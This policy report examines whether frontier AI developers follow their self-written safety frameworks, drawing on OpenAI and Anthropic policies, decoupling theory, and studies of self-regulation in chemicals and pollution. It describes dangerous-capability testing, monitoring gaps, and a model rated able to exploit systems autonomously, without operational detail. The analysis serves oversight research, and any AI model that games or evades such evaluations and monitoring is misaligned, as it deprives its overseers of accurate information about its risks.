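# When AI developers write their own safety testing plans: evidence on whether practice follows the paper

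## What a self-written testing plan is and how practice can part from it

A safety framework is an AI company's written plan for how it will test its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. Most of the companies that publish one are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each writes its own. The frameworks were voluntary for about two years. California, New York and the European Union have since built rules on them, so it now matters a good deal whether a company follows its framework and whether following it makes its models safer. Regulators have also relied on safety plans that food producers and chemical plants write for themselves.

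### One plan, from threshold to decision

The part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on biological weapons shows how such a plan works. It begins with a level of ability called High. A model reaches this level if it can give "novices", people with only a basic technical background in the field, real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021.

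To find out whether a model has got that far, OpenAI runs automated tests before release. The questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker might get past the refusals. The company decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can order slower work, such as studies in a real laboratory or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

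If the model has reached High, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. These could include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations and blocking dangerous ones, or limiting access to people OpenAI trusts. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members. The same person makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

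Much of this depends on judgement. The group weighs all the evidence when deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold, so a high test score is not decisive. OpenAI also gives no figure for how small the remaining risk must be.

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the cyberattack part of the plan to Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating in September, in *Path to Astra*. The threshold did trigger safeguards, but OpenAI halted only some of the work, whereas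 the plan requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI kept that promise depends on whether the new controls met such a standard, which outsiders cannot tell from the text.

Other developers use other names for the same parts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. A level like High is generally called a capability threshold, which is the level of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter, monitoring or protection against theft. When developers release a model, they publish a system card, which some call a model card. It describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they put in place, sometimes with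 parts removed for security or commercial reasons.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compares twelve frameworks. All twelve had a provision for updating the document, nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting a release. Thresholds for the same danger differed. For example, Anthropic at the time measured a model's help with weapons against the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. OpenAI now uses the online resources of 2021.

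Anthropic released the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing one, and four more joined later. Legislators then took up the idea. California's governor signed a law on frontier models in September 2025, New York's governor signed another in December, and in the EU a Code of Practice accompanies the AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes as they stood in June 2026 and finds that each includes a duty to have a safety framework. The state bills that became law were the modest ones, close to what the companies already did. California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024.

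### Three ways to write a testing duty

Laws of this sort are a form of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to write and follow its own risk-management plan without fixing what the plan must achieve or how. A regulator could instead prescribe the means, which here would be the test itself, or prescribe the result and leave the means to the firm. The invented wordings below show how each of the three forms might state a duty to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

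| Type of rule | The duty | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribes the test | "Before release, put these 200 laboratory questions to the model with its refusals switched off, and send us the scores." | The developer leaves out the test or runs it differently. |
| Prescribes the result | "No released model may raise the share of novices who complete these laboratory tasks by more than five percentage points." | Novices with the model do better than the limit allows, whatever tests the developer ran. |
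| Management-based | "Write a plan for finding out whether your models help novices make biological weapons, and for what you will do if they do. Publish it and follow it." | The developer has no plan, or does not follow the one it has. |

One law can combine these types. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 article on AI regulation, Coglianese and Crum accept that a regulator might prescribe how a chatbot must respond to requests for self-harm instructions while leaving the wider search for dangers to the developer's own plan.

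They argue for the plan because a regulator who prescribes a test has to know which test is right, and developers know far more about their systems than any regulator does. AI models also differ greatly from one another, have an enormous range of uses and keep changing, so a fixed test soon misses the danger. Regulators would struggle to prescribe results instead, because the harmful outputs may be too numerous to list, difficult to define, or impossible for an outsider to monitor. The remaining option is to rely on the firm, which can at least look for dangers in its own product as it builds it.

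Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, reach a similar position on a slightly different question, how specific the rules should be. They recommend that regulators begin with broad principles and let developers work out the detail, because safety practices are young and developers are best placed to improve them. They add that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. Their recommendation depends on regulators and third parties closely monitoring compliance, because developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They also say the rules should probably become more specific over time.

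Without such oversight, Coglianese and Crum warn, firms may "go through the motions" of producing the required plans and analyses. This is paper compliance, in which a firm meets a rule by creating documents and offices that change little in practice. Prescriptive rules can also lead to paper compliance, since detailed requirements can encourage a box-ticking attitude, as Schuett and colleagues point out. Under a management-based rule, though, the firm also writes the detailed requirements it has to meet.

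### Where paper and practice part

Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for two kinds of lasting gap. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation does not follow its formal policy. In means-ends decoupling, it follows the policy, but this does not achieve the policy's aim. Because the gap must last, a single late test is neither kind unless late testing becomes a habit.

People outside a company rarely see decoupling directly. They see a framework, some system cards, and occasionally an investigator's findings or a former employee's account. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for biological risk before release, and to hold back any model that gives novices real help. An observer could find five different things.

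- The developer does not take a step it promised: it releases a model on Monday and runs the biology test on Thursday.
- The developer takes the step, but the step does not serve its aim: testers put the questions to a version of the model that refuses to answer them, and record a low score.
- Managers reinterpret the text when a decision is due: the model turns out to help biology students, and they conclude that students were never the "novices" the plan had in mind.
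- The developer changes the text to fit the practice: after two releases without a test, "every new model" becomes "every major new model".
- The developer writes a thinner second document for the regulator: there it promises only "appropriate testing", and it keeps the list of tests in a voluntary document.

If they persist, the late test is policy-practice decoupling and the useless score is means-ends decoupling. The remaining cases are harder to classify because the developer can truthfully say that it complies. It has changed the framework's wording, or how it interprets that wording, instead of its practice, so its current conduct matches its current framework.

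How much an outsider can detect therefore depends on the records a company leaves. A change to the text is the easiest to detect, if someone has kept the old version. Anthropic lists earlier versions of its policy with the changes marked, and OpenAI attaches a change log. Reinterpretation is harder to detect because a company can do it in a meeting without changing the text. OpenAI commits to recording its advisory group's decisions and reasons internally, and to publishing its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise what it publishes. A reader of the system card needs to know enough about both biology and AI testing to spot a useless test.

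OpenAI has two frameworks that need to be compared clause by clause. It wrote the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the California and EU rules, but on publishing it OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. In some respects the new framework is broader. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the older one in 2025, and it counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a severe harm, while the older threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For the most dangerous models, the new framework is looser. The older one plainly calls for halting development, while the new one makes further development and release depend on whether the remaining risk is "acceptable".

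A change in the text does not prove decoupling either. Developers routinely revise these documents. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Sometimes the old plan was wrong. Under its first framework, OpenAI tested a model again once the safeguards were in place, and could release it if it scored "medium" or below. In 2025 it dropped this method as flawed and began examining each safeguard separately. If the company had kept the original method, it would have followed its plan but learned little about the risk, which is means-ends decoupling.

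Events can expose a gap in the plan too. Eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training as well as release. It gave two reasons, the Astra results and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both announcements point towards more duties for the company.

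Other revisions could be either an admission that a promise was unrealistic or a retreat from an inconvenient one. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that more than two years of use had taught it about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It also feared that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The timing of a revision helps to tell the two explanations apart, as does whatever the developer puts in place of the promise it removes. A change made just before a release that would have broken the old policy deserves more suspicion than one made months earlier.

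## Theories of why written plans and practice separate

Since the 1970s, researchers have proposed several explanations for decoupling. They disagree about whether managers intend it, and therefore about what would reduce it. Most studied schools, employers or industrial firms, so their conclusions apply to AI developers only where conditions are similar.

### Plans adopted for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, wanted to know why organisations keep adding offices, programmes and written procedures when research had so often found staff ignoring them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

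1. People come to see certain structures, such as a safety department, as something every responsible organisation has. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs "myths" because people accept them without checking that the structures work.
2. An organisation that adopts the structures gains legitimacy, which brings it money, support and protection from blame. One that lacks them looks negligent.
3. The structures are general, while the work varies from case to case, and outsiders demand structures that conflict with one another. Strict enforcement would get in the way of the work and put the inconsistencies on record.
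4. The organisation therefore keeps the structures, loosens their hold on daily work, and avoids inspections that would expose the gap.

A no-smoking sign helps protect an organisation against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Economic forecasts can serve the same purpose. Managers whose plans fail can point to the forecasts as proof that they acted prudently, even if nobody at the company believed them.

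Written plans and practice can separate without anyone lying. Managers, boards and government agencies assume that specialists are doing their jobs, because trust is easier to keep up than inspection. Meyer and Rowan insist that this good faith is not fraudulent. Staff who believe in the organisation often make things work informally, and the gap between plan and practice may help the organisation in the long run.

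Their theory applies most strongly where outsiders cannot judge the product. They point out that customers and governments can inspect a car but cannot so easily show that a high-school graduate was badly taught. An AI model's coding ability is like the car, since a programmer can test it in an afternoon. Its safeguards are more like the graduate, because even the developer may struggle to establish whether they would stop a determined attacker. If the theory is right, written plans and practice should separate more often in safety work than in work on coding ability.

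Powerful organisations also help create the structures that everyone then expects. Car makers, for instance, try to influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car. Safety frameworks likewise began as AI developers' own practice.

### Firms that define their own compliance

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman added the law to the explanation, using the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 as her case. The podcast Talking About Organizations explains in *Organizations and Law* that the act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance.

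Edelman's other premises were that the law controlled procedures more than results, and that enforcement was weak. Employers responded with visible measures, such as grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from firm to firm until they looked like the normal way to obey the law. Judges, who had no clear definition either, began to accept them as evidence of compliance. Edelman concluded that regulated firms can end up supplying much of a law's meaning, which she later called "legal endogeneity".

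The step about judges is the boldest, and it has some support. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies influenced how judges understood compliance with discrimination law. But Talking About Organizations notes that courts have sometimes held an employer liable despite its procedures.

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, reviewing Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016), picked out three conditions that lead to this kind of paper compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the rules. She saw all three in financial regulation, and they seem to hold for frontier AI too. Regulators have no agreed measure of how much a framework reduces catastrophic risk, and many of the specialists who could advise them on good testing work for the developers.

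Employers, however, invented their procedures in response to a law, while legislators wrote the AI laws around documents that developers already had. This could make it even easier for a regulator to treat the usual kind of framework as the definition of a good one. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (2024) raises the more cynical possibility that policymakers themselves expect only ceremonial adoption, which is hard to test because few legislators would admit to it.

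Krawiec's own theory gives a larger role to calculation by firms. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) describes how US law in many fields reduces or removes a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. A firm can easily imitate the outward features of such a programme, and courts and regulators have trouble telling the imitation from the real thing, especially after misconduct has occurred. Because some misconduct is profitable, a firm can gain by adopting an imitation programme, lowering its liability and carrying on as before. Honest firms lose as well, because they have to buy extra programmes to avoid harsh treatment when an employee eventually breaks the law.

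Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, which Krawiec quotes, a failure to prevent an offence did not by itself mean that a programme was ineffective. This is reasonable, since no programme catches everything, but it makes it hard to prove that a programme is a sham, because it weakens the most obvious evidence.

Krawiec gives two reasons why a firm might choose an ineffective programme. The expected penalty may be lower than the profit from misconduct, or the managers who run the programme may gain from the misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses. She accepts that most managers are probably sincere about obeying the law, but she objects to a legal reward for something so easy to copy.

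### Following a plan that does not work

All these accounts mainly concern firms whose practice falls short of their policy. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that means-ends decoupling, in which organisations carry out policies faithfully without achieving their aims, has become more common and does more damage. They reason that growing demands for accountability and transparency make it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies, while in many fields nobody can see clearly whether a policy produces its intended result.

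Bromley and Powell expect three consequences: organisations become more complicated inside as they add ways to monitor and evaluate the work, they reform themselves constantly, and they often divert resources from their main goals. Frontier developers show some of this, since they have advisory groups and revise their plans often, though a field that was learning quickly would also make frequent revisions.

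More detailed rules may not help. *Means versus ends in opaque institutional fields* (Wijen, 2014) describes a trade-off in voluntary sustainability standards between getting firms to comply and achieving the standard's goal. Where practices are hard to observe, standard setters prefer concrete, uniform rules because they can check whether firms follow them. But such rules suit complex problems badly, and firms may stop thinking about the goal. A legislator who prescribed a fixed set of tests for AI models might therefore reduce policy-practice decoupling (developers not doing what the policy says) but increase means-ends decoupling (developers following the policy without achieving its goal).

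### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke developed a theory of disaster plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which examines plans for large oil spills, nuclear accidents and nuclear war. Organisations that run dangerous systems need to convince the public that they could handle the worst case. But for some disasters they have too little experience to know what would work, and admitting this could lose them public support. They therefore write detailed plans based on optimistic assumptions, often by comparing the disaster with something familiar. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents". They serve mainly to persuade, though the planners may well believe in them.

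BP's response plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, which the federal regulator had approved, looks like a clear example. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate, BP had listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the Gulf's wildlife after copying material from government websites. None of these animals live there. The plan also used identical language to analyse how three worst-case spills of very different sizes would affect the shoreline.

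According to its plan, BP had access to equipment that could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, about eight times the flow from the well. Skimming boats collected around 3 percent of the oil. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, legislators disclosed that four other oil companies had very similar plans, three of which also mentioned walruses. Meyer and Rowan would expect this resemblance because they argue that organisations in one industry take their formal structures from the same sources.

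Clarke's point about missing experience fits the case less well, because BP and the regulator could have learned from an earlier spill how little oil a response was likely to recover. The Ixtoc I well blew out in the southern Gulf in 1979 and leaked for more than nine months.

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. A safety case is the kind of structured argument that OpenAI now wants to use for training its models. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, judged in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the Nimrod safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. One was that leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe, which probably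 caused the fire.

In its safety case for the Nimrod, BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", but gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for over thirty years, so the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

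Here too, competent engineers could have found the hazard by examining the aircraft and its records, so missing knowledge was not the main problem. Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were worth having, but he wanted them to be shorter and to be renamed "risk cases" to encourage people to look for dangers.

Both inquiries show that a regulator or an independent adviser can approve a very poor plan. Because both followed disasters, they are not evidence of how common such plans are. AI developers are closer than BP or BAE to the situation Clarke describes, because nobody has yet had to contain a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. Developers can at least rehearse parts of such a catastrophe, for example by paying experts to attack the safeguards.

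### When a self-written plan should work

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, are more optimistic. They argue that requiring firms to write their own plans makes most sense when firms or their technology vary too much for a single technical rule and the government cannot easily measure the result it cares about. Coglianese and Crum later saw both conditions in AI.

These conditions only show that the other types of rule would work badly. For plans to work well, firms must also have a reason to plan properly and then to do what they planned. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. A firm compares the cost of planning with the payoff it expects from carrying out the plan. Once it has planned, it knows the actual payoff and decides whether to go ahead. The government can attach one penalty to not planning and another to not carrying out the plan. Four situations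 are possible:

| Does planning look worthwhile to the firm? | Once it has planned, does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

A Massachusetts law requires companies to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to adopt any, on the assumption that planning is the only obstacle. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. In food safety, regulators usually need to enforce both planning and carrying out the plans, because people who fall ill can rarely trace the contamination to a particular processing plant. Coglianese and Lazer think the need to enforce both is likely the most common situation.

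Frontier developers wrote frameworks before any law required them, which suggests that they saw some benefit in planning. They have less incentive to follow a plan when it would delay a valuable model, so the government mainly needs to enforce that these developers carry out their plans.

Requiring firms to act on what their planning reveals can discourage them from planning, as Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with numbers. In their example, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, and the firm will do it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it, the average value of planning falls by $200,000, to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off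 not planning. By the same logic, a developer that must keep every promise in its framework has a reason to promise less and to avoid tests that could trigger expensive duties.

Coglianese and Lazer propose opening the planning itself to the regulator. The regulator needs to see the firm's data, have the expertise to judge whether the plan fits that data, and be able to check what the firm then does. A regulator can have excellent access and still lack expertise. The US government had inspectors in every meat plant, but a 2002 report by Congress's audit office found that they typically didn't know enough about microbes to evaluate the plants' plans.

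Coglianese and Crum similarly call for audits of AI firms, by the regulator or a third party, to deal with those that follow their plans only superficially. The rules would have to specify what information the auditors receive. They would also vary oversight according to a firm's record. A developer whose models had already leaked sensitive data, for example, might face more frequent monitoring or need the regulator to approve its plan. Whether audits would be enough is uncertain. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that management-based strategies can bring good results, but probably not reliably enough to be society's main way of protecting the environment.

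### The price of a broken promise

A simple calculation shows how much a fine can contribute. A firm that thinks only about money will keep a promise if

*p* × *F* + *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that someone detects a breach, *F* is the fine, *L* is what the firm expects to lose in other ways, and *C* is the cost of keeping the promise.

California's law caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported from a securities filing. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

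Suppose a developer of this size has promised a test that would delay a new model by two weeks. Customers would keep paying for its existing models, so the delay might cost only a small part of its revenue. Assuming the delay costs 1 percent of two weeks' revenue, *C* is about $26 million. If detection were certain, the fine would contribute $1 million and the other losses would have to exceed $25 million. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000. Even ten fines, for ten separate violations, would not cover the cost of the delay.

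The firm's incentive to keep its promise therefore comes almost entirely from the other losses, which could include customers who leave, staff who resign, lawsuits and stricter laws. Most of these also depend on someone finding out. If all of them do, and the chance of detection is one in ten, exposure would have to cost the firm about $258 million to make the promise worth keeping. At one in two, about $51 million would be enough. Better detection thus matters a great deal, mainly because it makes these other losses more likely, with the fine adding very little.

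The result is different for a cheap promise. If a required report costs $50,000 to prepare, a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine is enough to make a firm file it. A fine of this size could therefore get firms to file the paperwork while barely affecting their expensive decisions, which is the pattern Krawiec warns about.

### How promises can raise practice

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argue that a gap between words and conduct can be a stage on the way to improvement, whereas the theories so far mostly treat it as a sign of trouble. They write about corporate social responsibility, where companies often announce ideals that they do not yet meet. Their main premise is that talking is a form of action, because an announcement changes what people expect of a company and how its staff understand their work. Employees can then quote the ideal to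 their managers, and critics can quote it to the public. A company that spoke only about what it had already achieved would give them less to quote.

A published safety framework could help staff push for the testing it describes. An engineer who wants another month for testing has a stronger case if the company has publicly promised the test, and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has described this kind of pressure inside his company. Meyer and Rowan's theory is compatible with this, since they observe that staff who commit themselves to an organisation's public image often work hard to make it true.

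The argument depends on people being able to see the gap and safely complain about it. Staff who fear for their jobs will keep quiet, and outsiders cannot criticise a missed test they don't know about. The company must also leave the promise unchanged. If it weakens the promise whenever a deadline approaches, critics lose the standard they would hold it to.

Legal enforcement could also make plans less ambitious, because if a company risks a penalty for every ambitious promise, its lawyers will want fewer of them. Coglianese and Lazer's example suggests the same. A legislator may have to choose between modest promises that a court can enforce and ambitious ones that only staff and the public can press the company to keep.

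### What would tell the theories apart

A single missed test is compatible with almost all of these explanations. They make different predictions about the pattern over time.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (Meyer and Rowan) | Developers' frameworks look alike while their practices differ, and developers avoid close inspection. | Developers invite inspectors who are free to publish bad findings. |
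| Firms define compliance (Edelman) | Regulators and judges accept a framework of the usual kind as proof of compliance. | They reject such a framework because the testing behind it was poor. |
| Cosmetic compliance (Krawiec) | Developers keep cheap, visible promises and break costly ones that outsiders cannot check. | Developers keep costly promises even when nobody could detect a breach. |
| Means-ends decoupling (Bromley and Powell) | Developers follow their plans and add staff and reports, but risk does not fall. | Developers that follow their plans closely turn out to have safer models. |
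| Fantasy documents (Clarke) | Plans are detailed and confident about events that nobody has experienced, and exercises rarely change them. | Developers rehearse the plan and rewrite it when the rehearsal fails. |
| Aspirational talk (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen) | Staff and critics cite the promise, and practice moves towards it. | Developers weaken the promise when it falls due. |

More than one explanation may be right. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. It found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where companies left the response to local managers, some gaps were deliberate and others were unplanned. Two AI developers could therefore fail to run the same planned test for different reasons,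 and internal records would help show which reason applied. A memo comparing the cost of delay with the risk of exposure would suggest a deliberate gap, while evidence that each team thought another was running the test would suggest an unplanned one.

The arrival of an independent auditor would be an especially good test of these theories. If firms have been weighing the burden of each promise against the chance of being caught, they should start keeping the burdensome ones soon after that chance rises. If the plans are poor, the auditor will find that firms follow them, and the risk will not change. If firms want the plan mainly for legitimacy, they will try to limit what the auditor can see.

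## Statistical studies of self-written plans in other industries

Factories, chemical companies and banks have worked under plans or risk models they wrote themselves. Economists and sociologists have compared hundreds or thousands of firms in these industries to test whether those with such a plan do better than similar firms without one. The results range from a clear fall in pollution to the possibility that members of one programme polluted more.

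### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

From the late 1980s, Massachusetts and several other American states required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals but didn't tell them how much to cut. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared factories in 14 states with such laws to factories elsewhere, about 31,000 in all. Factories under a planning law cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others. The difference lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

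This is some of the best evidence that a legal duty to plan can change what firms do, because the factories could not choose whether the law applied to them. But states chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may also have been inspecting factories more often or facing angrier voters, which could explain some of the fall in releases. The effect later faded, perhaps because the first plans found the cheap improvements and later ones became routine, or because factories in other states caught up. If laws on AI frameworks follow the same course, a study of their first few years will overstate their lasting effect.

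*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted their programmes, together with a 1990 federal law, and also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

Both studies rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report their own releases. A factory must report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. A factory that cuts its use of a chemical from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 can therefore stop reporting it while releasing almost as much as before. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could also raise or lower the releases that factories report, depending on how well regulators can verify them.

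### A voluntary programme for chemical companies

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without naming an amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At the time of their study, the association required no outside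 checks and had never expelled a member for ignoring the codes.

King and Lenox asked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year, a small gap. Toxic releases from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half, but after 1990 the improvement sped up mainly among companies outside the programme, so the overall fall can't simply be credited to it.

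The comparison is open to selection bias because companies that join a programme may already differ from those that stay out. This can make a useless programme look effective if clean companies are keener to join, or a useful one look harmful if the keener companies have stubborn pollution problems. Larger, better-known and dirtier companies joined this programme more often. King and Lenox therefore also ran a version of the analysis that removed fixed differences between companies, so the estimated effect depended on those that joined or left during the period. The estimate still pointed to slower improvement, but it was no longer statistically significant. Few companies had changed status, so this version provided little evidence either way.

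Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, handled the selection problem differently. Companies join Responsible Care as a whole, while pollution varies from plant to plant. Suppose local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant gets cleaner or dirtier compared with similar plants, the programme is the likely cause. This reasoning fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learn in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant.

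With this method, the working paper found no sign that membership reduced pollution. Its main estimate was consistent with anything from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, relative to similar plants outside the programme. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants and puts the increase at about 16 percent. None of these estimates shows the promised benefit, but the size of the harm seems to depend on the sample and method, so the exact figure is uncertain.

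*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that membership did reduce accidents, by about two thirds. The codes covered both pollution and safety. A plausible reason companies followed the safety part and not the pollution part is that an explosion injures their own staff and destroys their own equipment, while people outside the plant bear most of the harm from toxic releases. Coglianese and Lazer's model would predict this difference. It suggests that an AI developer will follow the parts of its framework that protect its own business, such as guarding its models against theft, more faithfully than the parts that mainly protect strangers.

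From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to obtain third-party certification, the outside check that its critics had wanted. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and members may already have made the easiest safety improvements. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King still regards impartial checks, along with threats from governments or campaigners, as a mark of the more effective programmes. Whether a check works may depend on who pays for it and what the checker looks at, which randomised trials can test more directly.

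The industry's reputation did benefit. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. They found that this harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Meyer and Rowan would say the programme brought legitimacy whether or not it changed the work. But investors may have had a better reason for their confidence if members really were having fewer accidents.

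### Announcements, certificates and inspections

Responsible Care's codes were so loose that it is hard to tell when a member broke them. Share buyback plans are easier to check, because a company announces how much it will spend on its own shares and its accounts later show how much it spent. Investors often welcome the announcement because it commits managers to returning spare cash instead of spending it on their own projects.

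The sociologists James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed share buyback programmes at large American companies over six years. Some companies announced a programme and then did not carry it out. This happened more often where the chief executive had more power over the board, where the company had separated policy from practice before, and where it shared directors with companies that had done so. Firms thus seem to learn from one another that they can do this without penalty.

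The main threat to this conclusion is that a buyback announcement allows managers to buy shares but does not oblige them to. A company may sincerely intend to buy and then find that the price has risen or that it needs the cash. Such changes would not easily explain why the gap was wider under powerful chief executives, unless their companies also faced them more often. The finding is relevant to AI developers whose chief executive makes the final decision on a release, because the board may be the only body inside the company that can hold the chief executive to the framework.

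Certification does not guarantee that a facility follows its own plan either. To be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a facility sets its own environmental goals and builds a system for pursuing them, and an outside auditor checks the system. The standard sets no limit on pollution. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that some certified facilities used the system in daily work while others did little beyond obtaining the certificate. Facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it badly. However, a well-run facility may be good at both implementing the standard and controlling pollution, so the standard may not have caused the difference.

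In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked for conditions that make firms keep such promises. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under a federal policy, a facility that found, disclosed and fixed its own violations could receive a lower penalty. By using the policy, a facility in effect promised to police itself. Short and Toffel asked which facilities went on to comply better.

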